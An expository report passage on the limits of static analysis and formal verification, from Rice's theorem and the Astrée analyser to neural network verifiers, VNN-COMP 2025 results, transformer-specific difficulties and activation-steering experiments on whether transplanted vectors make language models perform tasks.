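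For the loop with the limit of 42, one can avoid widening by solving an equation. If i lies in [0, h] before a pass, then, leaving the assertion aside, its largest possible value afterwards is the larger of h and min(h + 1, 42). The interval is an invariant when

h = max(h, min(h + 1, 42)).

Every h from 42 upwards satisfies this, and no smaller h does, so the best invariant is [0, 42]. Monniaux describes solvers that can find the smallest solution automatically for some kinds of program. The imprecision here came from the method used to find the invariant rather than from the domain.

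### Why an analyser cannot have everything

Better domains and search methods can remove particular false alarms, but no analyser can remove all of them for programs in general. Suppose a tool V always finishes and always reports correctly whether a given program can ever divide by zero. We could then write a program D that runs V on D's own text, divides by zero if V reports that D never does, and stops without dividing if V reports that D can. V is wrong about D in both cases, so no such tool can exist.

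Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for all programs, so no analyser for it can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Cousot calls this combination an "excluded miracle", because a perfect abstraction exists mathematically but no computer can compute it.

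Designers of automatic tools therefore have to give something up. Bounded model checking explores only the beginning of each execution, so it can miss later errors. Other methods may run forever on some programs. Abstract interpretation always finishes and never misses an error of the kind it checks for, but every such analyser fails to prove infinitely many safe programs safe.

Programmers can also help the tool by annotating their code. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues expect most sound tools to rely on such annotations. They point out that a little extra information can turn an undecidable problem into one solvable in time proportional to the size of the program.

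Another option is to ask a narrower question. Monniaux describes an exact analysis of caches, the small fast memories in which processors keep recently used data. It determines whether a given block of data can still be in the cache when the program needs it. In the caches he considers, new data replaces the block that has gone unused for longest. The analysis can therefore record just which other blocks the program has used since it last used the given one, and ignore their order without losing precision.

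The cache analysis is exact only for a simplified model in which every branch of the program can go either way. If a program tests the same flag twice in a row, real runs take the same branch both times, but the model also allows one branch and then the other. Within the model, there is only one correct result, which makes the analyser easier to test. When Monniaux and his colleagues compared their analyser with a slower exact method, they found a subtle bug.

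Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run for an unlimited time. It does not apply to a finite device such as Dijkstra's multiplier, which we could in principle verify by testing every possible input. A transformer that computes one token from a prompt of limited length also has a finite number of possible inputs and takes a fixed number of steps. The theorem therefore does not rule out a sound and complete verifier for such a model, though the amount of computation required is an obstacle.

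### Completeness for a particular input

An analyser does not need to be complete for every possible set of inputs if the user cares about only one. Write A(X) for γ(α(X)), the set of all values that the best description of X covers. Global completeness requires

A(f(X)) = A(f(A(X)))

for every set X. Local completeness requires it only for a given X. With intervals, the absolute value is locally complete for {1, 3}, where both sides are {1, 2, 3}. It is not locally complete for {−1, 1}, where the left side is {1} and the right side is {0, 1}. For {−1, 0, 1} it is locally complete again, because 0 is now a real result. If the domain describes X exactly, so that A(X) = X, every program is locally complete for X.

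Baldan and colleagues use local completeness to repair false alarms one at a time. In one example, a car waits at a red light, starts moving after the light turns green, and may stop again when it turns yellow. The goal is to prove that whenever the light is green, the car will be driving at the next step. This is true, but in their abstract domain the best description of "green light, car stopped or driving" also covers a car driving at a yellow light. That car may stop next, so the analysis raises a false alarm. Their method detects that the step is not locally complete and adds a description that covers only the two green states. The theory then requires one more description, and with both added, the analysis can prove the property.

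Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove that no general method can determine in advance which programs an abstract domain handles without loss. Their result covers every domain except the one whose only description is "anything", and every non-empty set of inputs X that the domain does not describe exactly. Even a procedure that runs for ever cannot list exactly the programs that are locally complete for X (those the domain handles without loss on X), or exactly the programs that are not.

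They also prove, more encouragingly, that for most domains in practical use, a mechanical transformation can turn any program into one that is locally complete for X. The new program behaves like the old one, except that on inputs in A(X) it runs for ever if the result would fall outside A(f(X)). For the absolute value with X = {−1, 1}, A(X) is {−1, 0, 1} and A(f(X)) is {1}. The new program still returns 1 for −1 and 1, but runs for ever on 0. This removes the spurious result 0, so the best interval for the output is [1, 1].

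The transformation never changes what a program does on the inputs in X, because the results for those inputs always lie in A(f(X)). If the program was already locally complete, the transformation doesn't change what it computes on any input. Applying the transformation to all programs in turn therefore produces a list with at least one program for every function that some locally complete program computes. Carpenter and Giacobazzi call such a list a covering. The list doesn't show whether a given program was locally complete before the transformation. The theorem also concerns the best approximation of the whole program, and an analyser that works instruction by instruction may still lose precision.

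### What Astrée achieved

Since no analyser can be precise for all programs, the developers of Astrée aimed for precision on one kind. Astrée, developed at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris from 2001, checks programs written in C for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and access beyond the end of an array. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. Analysing the software's 132,000 lines of C took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Airbus then used Astrée on the control software of the A380 before that aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

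A sound tool is of little use if its users cannot work through its warnings. The École Normale Supérieure puts the typical false alarm rate of general-purpose analysers at 10 to 20 percent of a program's basic operations. Even at 1 percent, a program with 100,000 operations would produce 1,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to examine each one in case it was real. Drawing on their experience at Airbus, Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even the few false alarms Astrée first produced had to be eliminated.

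Astrée's developers achieved this by adding abstract domains for the patterns that occur in control software. One of their examples is a program that stores in a variable B whether X is zero, and later divides by X only if B is false. An analyser that describes B and X separately would lose the connection between them and raise a false alarm. Astrée avoids this by tracking the connection. Another domain handles digital filters, which compute each new output from earlier inputs and outputs. For one filter, Astrée proves that the output stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

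Astrée also has to account for rounding in computer arithmetic, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not apply to the program that runs. In ordinary mathematics, (x + 1) − (x − 1) is always 2. In a short C program on the project's page, where x is about 10¹⁵ and the intermediate results have limited precision, the answer is 134,217,728.

Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion (functions that call themselves) or that request memory while running. A proof that no run-time error can occur doesn't show that the software flies the aircraft correctly. *INS*, from the French research agency ANR, attributes Astrée's absence of false alarms to its focus on one class of properties and one class of programs.

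### Tools that accept missed errors

Most analysis tools have to handle whatever code programmers write, and their designers usually accept some unsoundness. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, states that its authors know of no realistic whole-program analysis tool without some deliberately unsound choices. Such tools typically have a sound core that covers all behaviours of the common language features, but they ignore some possible behaviours of a few difficult features.

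A standard example is "eval" in JavaScript, which runs a piece of text as code. The text may come from anywhere, so a sound analyser would often have to assume that "eval" could do anything, and it could then prove almost nothing about the rest of the program. Many analysers assume instead that "eval" does nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance. The manifesto's term for this compromise is "soundy".

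The manifesto mainly calls on researchers to state exactly what their analyses leave out and to measure how much difference this makes. It does not defend every unsound tool. A claim of soundness "except for eval" means little if, as the manifesto reports, nearly every large JavaScript program uses "eval".

Cousot objects when this compromise is presented as verification. He requires every formal method to cover all possible executions, and he considers methods that explore only some of them incorrect. The École Normale Supérieure uses the name "static testing" for tools that look only for the most likely errors. The manifesto is about tools for general industrial programs in mainstream languages, so the A340 result does not refute it. Astrée stays sound by restricting the programs it accepts, while a soundy tool accepts more programs but ignores some of their behaviours. A user of Astrée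 can see whether a program falls within its limits, but a user of a soundy tool has to know which behaviours it ignored and whether they occur in the program.

Xie and colleagues argue that the choice between sound and unsound tools should depend on the errors a tool misses, the computing time it needs and the time its users spend on it. They predicted that unsound tools would usually come first, and that sound ones would follow where soundness takes little extra time or a single missed error could be catastrophic. They give the historical example of type systems, which check, for instance, that a program does not treat text as a number. The type systems of C and C++ in the 1980s were deliberately unsound. Java, the first widely used language with a type system intended to be sound, arrived in the mid-1990s.

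Whether a security analysis needs to be sound depends on its purpose. The manifesto lists security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness, while Xie and colleagues name security-critical software as a likely target for sound analysis. Both can be right, because a tool that finds half of a program's vulnerabilities is valuable to the people who fix them, but an attacker needs only one that the tool missed.

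The terms "sound" and "complete" can cause confusion because authors use them in opposite ways. Xie and colleagues trace "soundness" to logic, where a system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. A verifier tries to prove that a program has no errors, so a sound verifier never misses one. But some authors think of a bug finder as proving that a program has an error. They call a tool sound if all the errors it reports are real, and complete if it misses none. This reverses the meanings used in this report, so calling a tool "sound" is informative only if we also say what the tool is supposed to prove.

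## How much can already be proved about neural networks?

Abstract interpretation carries over to neural networks because a trained network is a program, and usually one without loops, so an analyser needs no widening. False alarms come instead from the network's many nonlinear operations. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, write a specification as a pair of formulas. The precondition φ defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition ψ defines the acceptable outputs. For a network f, the verifier has to prove

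f(φ) ⊆ ψ,

which means that every input in φ leads to an output in ψ. An input in φ whose output lies outside ψ is a counterexample.

The most common specification is local robustness, where φ contains every input within a small distance ε of one test image and ψ requires the network to put them all in the same class. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only ones close to that image. Global properties do not depend on a test input, and proving them gives a stronger guarantee. Singh and colleagues note that global properties are hard to formulate for images and language, because a single pixel or a single coordinate of a word's vector has no clear meaning by itself.

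Both kinds of property usually concern one run at a time. The requirement that a transplanted vector leave other features of the output unchanged, however, compares two runs, M(x) and Mᵥ(x). Singh and colleagues call such specifications relational.

### One small network, three methods

Verifiers work best on networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes

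p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = p + q.

At most one of p and q can be positive, so y is the distance between the two inputs and its maximum is 1. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which applies the interval analysis of programs layer by layer. Both differences lie in [−1, 1], ReLU turns each interval into [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2]. The method cannot rule out a value above 1.5, so it raises a false alarm. For y to reach 2, x₁ − x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals do not record that p and q depend on the same difference.

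DeepPoly and CROWN, two methods from 2018 and 2019, keep this connection by bounding each neuron with linear expressions. If z lies between a and b, with a below zero and b above it, the graph of ReLU stays below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a).

With z = x₁ − x₂, a = −1 and b = 1, this gives p ≤ (1 + z)/2 and q ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the claim.

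For deeper networks, the verifier rewrites each bound in terms of the previous layer, repeating this back to the inputs before it substitutes any numbers. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network with two outputs, where the aim is to prove that the first is always larger. Intervals give [0, 10] for the first output and [−4, 4] for the second, which overlap and so cannot prove it. Linear expressions give [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which prove that the first output is always larger.

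The third method is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then p lies in [0, 1] and q is 0, so y is at most 1. In the other case, p and q swap roles and the bound is the same. After the split, plain intervals are enough to prove the claim. Branch-and-bound repeats this step automatically. It first computes a bound for the whole input set. If the bound is too loose, it splits the set or fixes the sign of some ReLU's input, then bounds each part separately.

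Splitting can succeed where linear bounds fail. Add a second layer to the network that computes

m = p − ReLU(p − q).

This is the smaller of p and q, so m is always 0. To bound m from above, the verifier needs a lower bound on the new ReLU. Any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, because ReLU(w) ≥ αw. Combining it with the upper bounds on p and q gives

m ≤ (1 − α)p + αq ≤ ½ + (½ − α)z.

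DeepPoly uses a slope of 0 or 1, and either choice gives only m ≤ 1. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slope, which here is ½, and gives m ≤ ½. At every slope, then, the analyser raises a false alarm on the true claim that m ≤ 0.4. But if we first assume z ≥ 0, then p = z and q = 0, and the linear expressions give exactly m = z − z = 0. The other case, where z is negative, also gives 0. Urban also describes methods that bound several ReLUs jointly, which can keep some of these connections without splitting into cases.

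### Complete verifiers and their cost

A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The network is linear within each pattern, so if φ and ψ consist of linear inequalities, standard methods can decide whether the pattern contains a counterexample. Checking every pattern then settles the question, so a verifier for ReLU networks can be both sound and complete, which Rice's theorem rules out for programs in general. However, a complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach the right answer if it has enough time, and a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

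Singh and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and others that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are all about equally hard in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every instance of any of them quickly. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables.

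A logical formula can be encoded as a neural network in which each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "A or not B or C" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C), which outputs 1 if the condition is violated and 0 if it holds. Further neurons can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. An input for which all these neurons output 0 is a solution to the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such formula quickly.

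Real problems can be much easier than the worst case. If the input to a ReLU keeps the same sign throughout φ, the verifier never has to split on it, and this may be true of most ReLUs when the input set is small. The way the network is written matters too, as it does for ordinary programs. The Relusplitter benchmark turns a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify, because more of its ReLUs have inputs that can change sign.

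Faster methods give up completeness. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies as few as three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They also constructed sets of well-separated points that no network with a single hidden layer can classify in a way that interval analysis can prove robust. Better training cannot remove these limits, but it can make many particular claims easier to prove. In certified training, developers run a verifier during training and adjust the weights to tighten its bounds. Singh and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy considerably if the verifier is imprecise.

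### Results from the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers every year on shared problems. Its seventh edition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon. The figures below come from the report on the sixth, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Seven tools took part, and there were 25 sets of problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

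The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. The table shows its results on seven sets of problems.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs covered by one claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits (2–6 inputs) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
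| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box in a 30-dimensional space | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to one image | 137 | 38 | 25 |
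| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values of one image | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Verification tools have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks. When researchers first verified these networks, a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

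A network's parameter count is a poor guide to the strength of a guarantee about it. VGG-16 is larger than the smallest GPT-2, but its 17 proofs cover only modifications of particular images. The controller certificates are tiny networks, but the proofs about them cover every state within the stated limits. In another set of problems, the inputs were the views from a camera that moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. All these networks are far smaller than current language models.

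The sentence classifiers come closest to language. One task, for example, is to recognise whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the vector. The benchmark's creators generated variations of a sentence and used the smallest box containing their vectors as the input set. The proof shows that the small network classifies every point in this box correctly. It does not cover Sentence-BERT, which might place another paraphrase outside the box. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because a point in the box need not be the vector of any sentence.

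### Why transformers are harder

The two vision transformers in the competition had two and three layers, with three attention heads in each. Their creators made them small because transformers are difficult to verify. The creators also removed images that a simple linear method could handle and most of those with a known counterexample, so the 62.5 percent success rate applies to the harder cases. The next best tool proved 41.5 percent.

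An attention head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where each row of Q, K and V is a linear function of the vector at one token position. The head multiplies rows of Q and K to obtain scores, which determine how much information each position receives from the others. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these to average the rows of V. Unlike a ReLU, which has one input, a product has two inputs that can both vary, and softmax has one for every token it attends to.

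Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, trace many false alarms to the products. Suppose q and k both lie in [−1, 1]. Two planes that always lie on or above the product qk are

1 + q − k and 1 − q + k.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives −1 there, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first gives −1 and the second gives 3. Taking the smaller value at each point gives a better bound than either plane alone, but that bound is not linear, and a verifier that tracked both planes for every product would face exponentially many combinations. A single attention score in the smallest GPT-2 is a sum of 64 such products.

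Liu and colleagues solve this by writing the smaller of the two bounds with a ReLU, as in the second layer of the small network above, where p − ReLU(p − q) gave the smaller of p and q. They can then apply the existing methods for bounding ReLUs. They tested this on ten models trained to recognise the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. The input sets allowed the vectors of selected words to move by up to a distance ε. Across 1,400 problems, their bounds were usually tighter than those of the previous best method, though they took longer to compute.

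In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solve part of the problem exactly for softmax. The verifier starts with an interval for each of K tokens' scores and a fixed coefficient for each token, which is how much a unit of weight on that token adds to the output. They prove that the output is smallest when the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest possible scores and all the others have their lowest. The verifier therefore only has to find where to divide the list of tokens sorted by coefficient. That leaves K + 1 candidates to check, instead of the 2ᴷ ways to set every score to one end of its interval. For 49 tokens, that is 50 candidates instead of about 560 trillion.

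In small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with a robustness proof from 20.3 to 77.8 percent, for pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. On artificial attention problems, the method proved 18 percent of cases with four tokens, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32 or more.

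Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better using only the coefficients and the separate intervals. Any improvement has to use relationships that the intervals lose, such as two scores rising and falling together. Separate intervals caused the same problem for p and q in the small ReLU network.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, adds a third difficulty. It subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the vector's standard deviation, which depends on the input. If the input set includes vectors with a very small standard deviation, the division can magnify small differences by a large factor. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalisation instead, which applies a fixed linear formula once training is over.

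There is a limit to how bad this can get. After normalisation, the numbers z₁, …, z_d add up to zero and their squares add up to d (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If one of them is t, the others must add up to −t, so their squares add up to at least t²/(d − 1). Hence

t² + t²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives |t| ≤ √(d − 1).

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit to stop errors from growing without bound across the layers of models the size of GPT-2. The limit holds for any input, but it is very loose. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768, so each normalised number lies between about −27.7 and 27.7, while its typical size is around 1. A verifier that falls back on this limit loses nearly all information about the prompt.

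Memory is also an obstacle to verifying large networks of any kind. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, from 2025, proposes dividing the proof into smaller problems. For example, one could prove that the first half of a network always produces activations in some set A, and separately that the second half turns everything in A into an acceptable output. It is difficult to find a set A that is large enough for the first proof and small enough for the second.

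### From one prompt to all prompts

GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, each from a vocabulary of 50,257. Its possible full-length prompts are finite in number, but there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ of them, far too many to test.

A robustness proof for a transformer usually covers all vectors within a distance ε of the original word vectors, but only 50,257 points in the embedding space stand for actual tokens. If ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the proof covers infinitely many vectors but only one actual prompt, the original. A box large enough to contain every token at every position would also contain a huge number of vectors that correspond to no text, and current bounds become too loose on much smaller sets.

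If the model can write to an unlimited external memory, call tools and run without a time limit, the whole system is a general program, and Rice's theorem applies to it. Even without tools, idealised transformers can be Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, and *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites several papers on this. These results assume resources that no physical model has, such as unlimited running time. Singh and colleagues argue that neural network verification is undecidable in general because networks are programs, but this does not apply to a single run of a model like GPT-2.

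### When a proof is wrong

A verifier that is sound in theory can still give a wrong answer. One reason is that computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on each.

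Rounding affected the 2025 competition. Some counterexamples violated a specification on one machine but satisfied it on another, a problem Kaulen and colleagues had not seen in earlier years. They published two sets of scores, one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. According to its developers, the verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding, as Astrée does for aircraft software. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state that their soundness theorems are about real numbers, but that they ran their main experiments in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They also describe a version of their softmax calculation that tracks rounding.

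Verifiers can also contain bugs, and these are hard to detect because the right answer is usually unknown. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the competition counts the proof as correct. SoundnessBench, created by the α,β-CROWN team to address this, is a set of problems with counterexamples hidden where standard searches tend to miss them. Every specification in it is false, so any reported proof is wrong. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18.

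SobolBox, one of the tools in the competition, reports that a property holds if its search finds no violation, although a failed search is not a proof. It samples points from the input set and improves the most promising ones. Its author describes the resulting reports as "high-confidence but unsound". On the sentence classifiers, with the tolerance applied, its reports that a property held were correct 413 times, and it received 403 penalties for wrong results.

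Kaulen and colleagues want future competitions to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A small checker is easier to get right than a large verifier full of optimisations. If a bug in the verifier produced a faulty proof, the checker would reject it, so the bug could not lead to a false guarantee.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) applies the same principle to building the verifier. Experts usually derive the sound counterpart of each network operation by hand, but Gu and colleagues use a language model to write these rules. Their system first checks each proposed rule for syntax and type errors, and a second model tries to repair any it finds. An automated theorem prover then tests the soundness condition for every possible description at once, and either proves the rule sound or returns a counterexample.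 If the rule fails, the system measures how far it is from sound and gives the language model this score and the counterexample for its next attempt.

One operation the researchers tried was HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. The system found a sound DeepPoly rule for it. The researchers knew of no published rule that was sound for all inputs, so the language model could not simply have copied one. The model's mistakes cannot make an accepted rule unsound, because acceptance depends only on the theorem prover. But the proof covers only the mathematical rule, not the program that translates it into code or the floating-point arithmetic that the code uses.

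## Does a transplanted representation make the model carry out the operation?

Current verifiers cannot handle a whole language model, so a proof about a transplanted vector would need some structure that makes it shorter. The term "task representation" suggests one, an internal variable that names the operation to perform. Suppose the vector v sets this variable to "translate into Spanish", and the later layers read it and carry out whichever operation it names. The proof then splits into two smaller ones. The first shows that inserting v sets the variable to that value on every prompt in D. The second shows that the later layers translate correctly whenever the variable has that value.

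A vector can also produce correct answers without setting any such variable. It might raise the scores of all Spanish words, so that the model outputs the one that best fits the text. After "house", this could give "casa", just as translation would. After "the opposite of hot is", it could give "frío" (cold), whereas translating "hot" gives "caliente". Tests on single words would not distinguish these mechanisms, but the two-part proof works only when the vector sets the variable.

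In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve propose a test for this difference. They write a false value into the model's activations, vary the next operation, and check whether the model's result is what that operation would give for the false value.

### Editing a written state

The test requires a task with a fully known rule, so the researchers used walks among eight states. Each state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves the walk has made, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. Move Q followed by move T gives the same visible part as T followed by Q, but the opposite hidden bit. The task had two versions, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈. Making move T twice restores the starting state in D₈ but flips the hidden bit in Q₈.

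Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write down the state after every move. They then edited the activation h in layer 12, at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit of the current state s. The new activation was

h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s)),

where s̃ is the same state with its hidden bit flipped, μ(s) is the average activation in state s, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace. The residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. The written text stayed the same, so it now disagreed with the activation. If the next move is m, a model that computes from the activation should write the hidden bit of m applied to s̃.

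The model carried out the transplanted operation in 80 percent of cases for Q₈ and 91 percent for D₈. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in the dimensions outside the chosen subspace, worked in about 2 percent of cases.

An edit might still pass this test by carrying an answer with it, so the researchers kept the edited state and swapped the next move for another. The model's output changed accordingly, agreeing with the result of the actual move more often than with that of the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. In another control, they transplanted an activation from a real run that had reached s̃ and then continued to a different hidden bit. The model followed the current move in 80 percent of cases in Q₈ and 90 percent in D₈, rather than copying the next bit from that run.

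The experiment also worked in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93 and 94 percent. Agreement stayed near chance in models without the special training and in models trained on the same walks to write only the final state. The editable variable therefore came from training the model to write down each state, and ordinary models may not have one for a given task.

A variable like this could shorten a proof. In Q₈, a single attention connection, from the written bit to the next one, accounts for 94 percent of the edit's effect. In D₈, the effect is more spread out, and blocking four connections together removes 69 percent of it. However, the model follows the rule in only 80 or 91 percent of cases. The edit also changes the value that an operation acts on, whereas a task representation is supposed to encode the operation itself.

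### Function vectors and natural activations

Shih and colleagues next tested whether function vectors, the summed average outputs of selected attention heads, work in the same way. A function vector for the hidden bit in Q₈ produced the intended next state in 64 percent of new cases, compared with 80 percent for the direct edit. But only 6 to 13 percent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, so the two methods produced similar behaviour through largely different changes.

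Word tasks such as translation have no known variable to edit, so the researchers tested a weaker idea, which they call the correspondence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a function vector recreates the activation that the model produces when it performs the task. If so, transplanting that natural activation at the same layer should also make the model perform the task, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural change.

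They chose past tenses for Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector after layer 7, and English–Spanish translation for Llama-3.1-8B, adding it after layer 8. Each model had 64 test prompts, each containing ten examples with shuffled answers. Each test prompt was paired with a prompt that had the same examples with correct answers. As a reference, the researchers replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. Both models then gave the right answer a higher probability than a fixed alternative on all 64 prompts. The logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities rose by an average of 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which corresponds to multiplying the ratio by about 82 and 14. The table gives each intervention's effect as a fraction of this gain in the logarithm.

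| Intervention | Qwen, past tenses | Llama, translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

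Both predictions failed. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen (210.80 against 2.74) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22 against 0.78). The vector at natural size and the natural activation at a single layer both did almost nothing. In Llama, only the right vector had a clear effect. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked slightly better than the right one, so a proof that assumed the vector meant "past tense" would start from a false premise.

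These numbers partly reflect how the researchers built and placed the vectors. They used three attention heads in Qwen and multiplied the result by 15, and used one head in Llama and multiplied its result by 10. Todd and colleagues summed at least ten heads and added the sum without scaling it. The researchers also inserted their vectors at layer 7 or 8, before the layers that contain their selected heads. In a normal run, the model has not yet computed those heads' outputs at that point, so it is unsurprising that the natural activation there does not trigger the task. Hendel and colleagues showed with their task vectors that one natural activation can trigger a task at a well-chosen layer, but a function vector can work without resembling a natural activation.

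Shih and colleagues point out that they examined only one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. They also replaced activations only at the last token. The model might represent the task at other tokens, spread it over several activations, or form it later in the network.

In a further experiment, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. The task-specific effect survived only if they waited until layers 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. This is evidence that the model doesn't quickly convert the vector into another lasting representation of the task. The later layers could still be using the vector itself.

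The researchers also changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment in 93 percent of cases and Llama in 70 percent. The vector's effect did not switch with the labels, so the vector was not simply a signal to give the correct answer.

### One activation and several later operations

The test with edited states requires knowing the variable in advance. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) search for such variables without naming them first. They look for an internal code that many later computations use, just as many programs can use the same component through an interface, or API.

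Their method, forked futures, saves the activation h before the prompt reveals what the model must do. It then continues the prompt with different operations k and records the model's distribution over answers, σₖ(h), for each. Two activations count as equivalent if these distributions are close for all the operations tried. For example, suppose register a holds 3 in two programs, while register b holds 5 in one and 7 in the other. Asking for a gives the same answer in both, but copying b into a and then asking for a gives different answers.

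Ma and colleagues compress the activations into short codes and compare four possible designs:

- Shared: one code serves all later operations.
- Local: each operation has its own code.
- Mixture: a gate combines shared and local codes.
- Distributed: many components hold the information, with no central code.

The best design describes the model's answers on new data in the fewest units of information, including those needed for the code's own parameters, while still reproducing the answers closely enough. On puzzles about relations, programs and proofs, Shared was the best design in both of the models that the researchers studied in detail. It scored 1.292 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 1.508 for Local, the next best. In Llama-3-8B, the scores were 1.187 and 1.481. All four designs reproduced the answers about equally well, so Shared's advantage is that it needs less information to do so.

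A short description does not prove that the model uses the code, so Ma and colleagues transplanted codes between runs. With the shared code, 91 percent of transplants had the intended effect and 88 percent of the other recorded values stayed the same. The figures for local codes were 72 and 75 percent. The researchers then blocked the paths between the code and the later computations that appeared to use it. They measured the share of the transplant's effect that disappeared:

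(total effect − effect with the paths blocked) / total effect.

This was 0.749 for the identified paths and 0.150 for comparable paths elsewhere in the network.

To measure the method's error rate, the researchers built 16 small transformers, four of each design, and had the method classify them. It got 14 right. Both mistakes were on Local models, one labelled Mixture and the other Shared. For verification, a false "Shared" is the more serious mistake, because it corresponds to an analyser reporting a property that does not hold. The method made this mistake on one of the 12 models of other designs, a rate of 8.3 percent, above the researchers' tolerance of 5 percent. With so few models, the true rate is very uncertain, and its 95 percent upper bound is about 34 percent.

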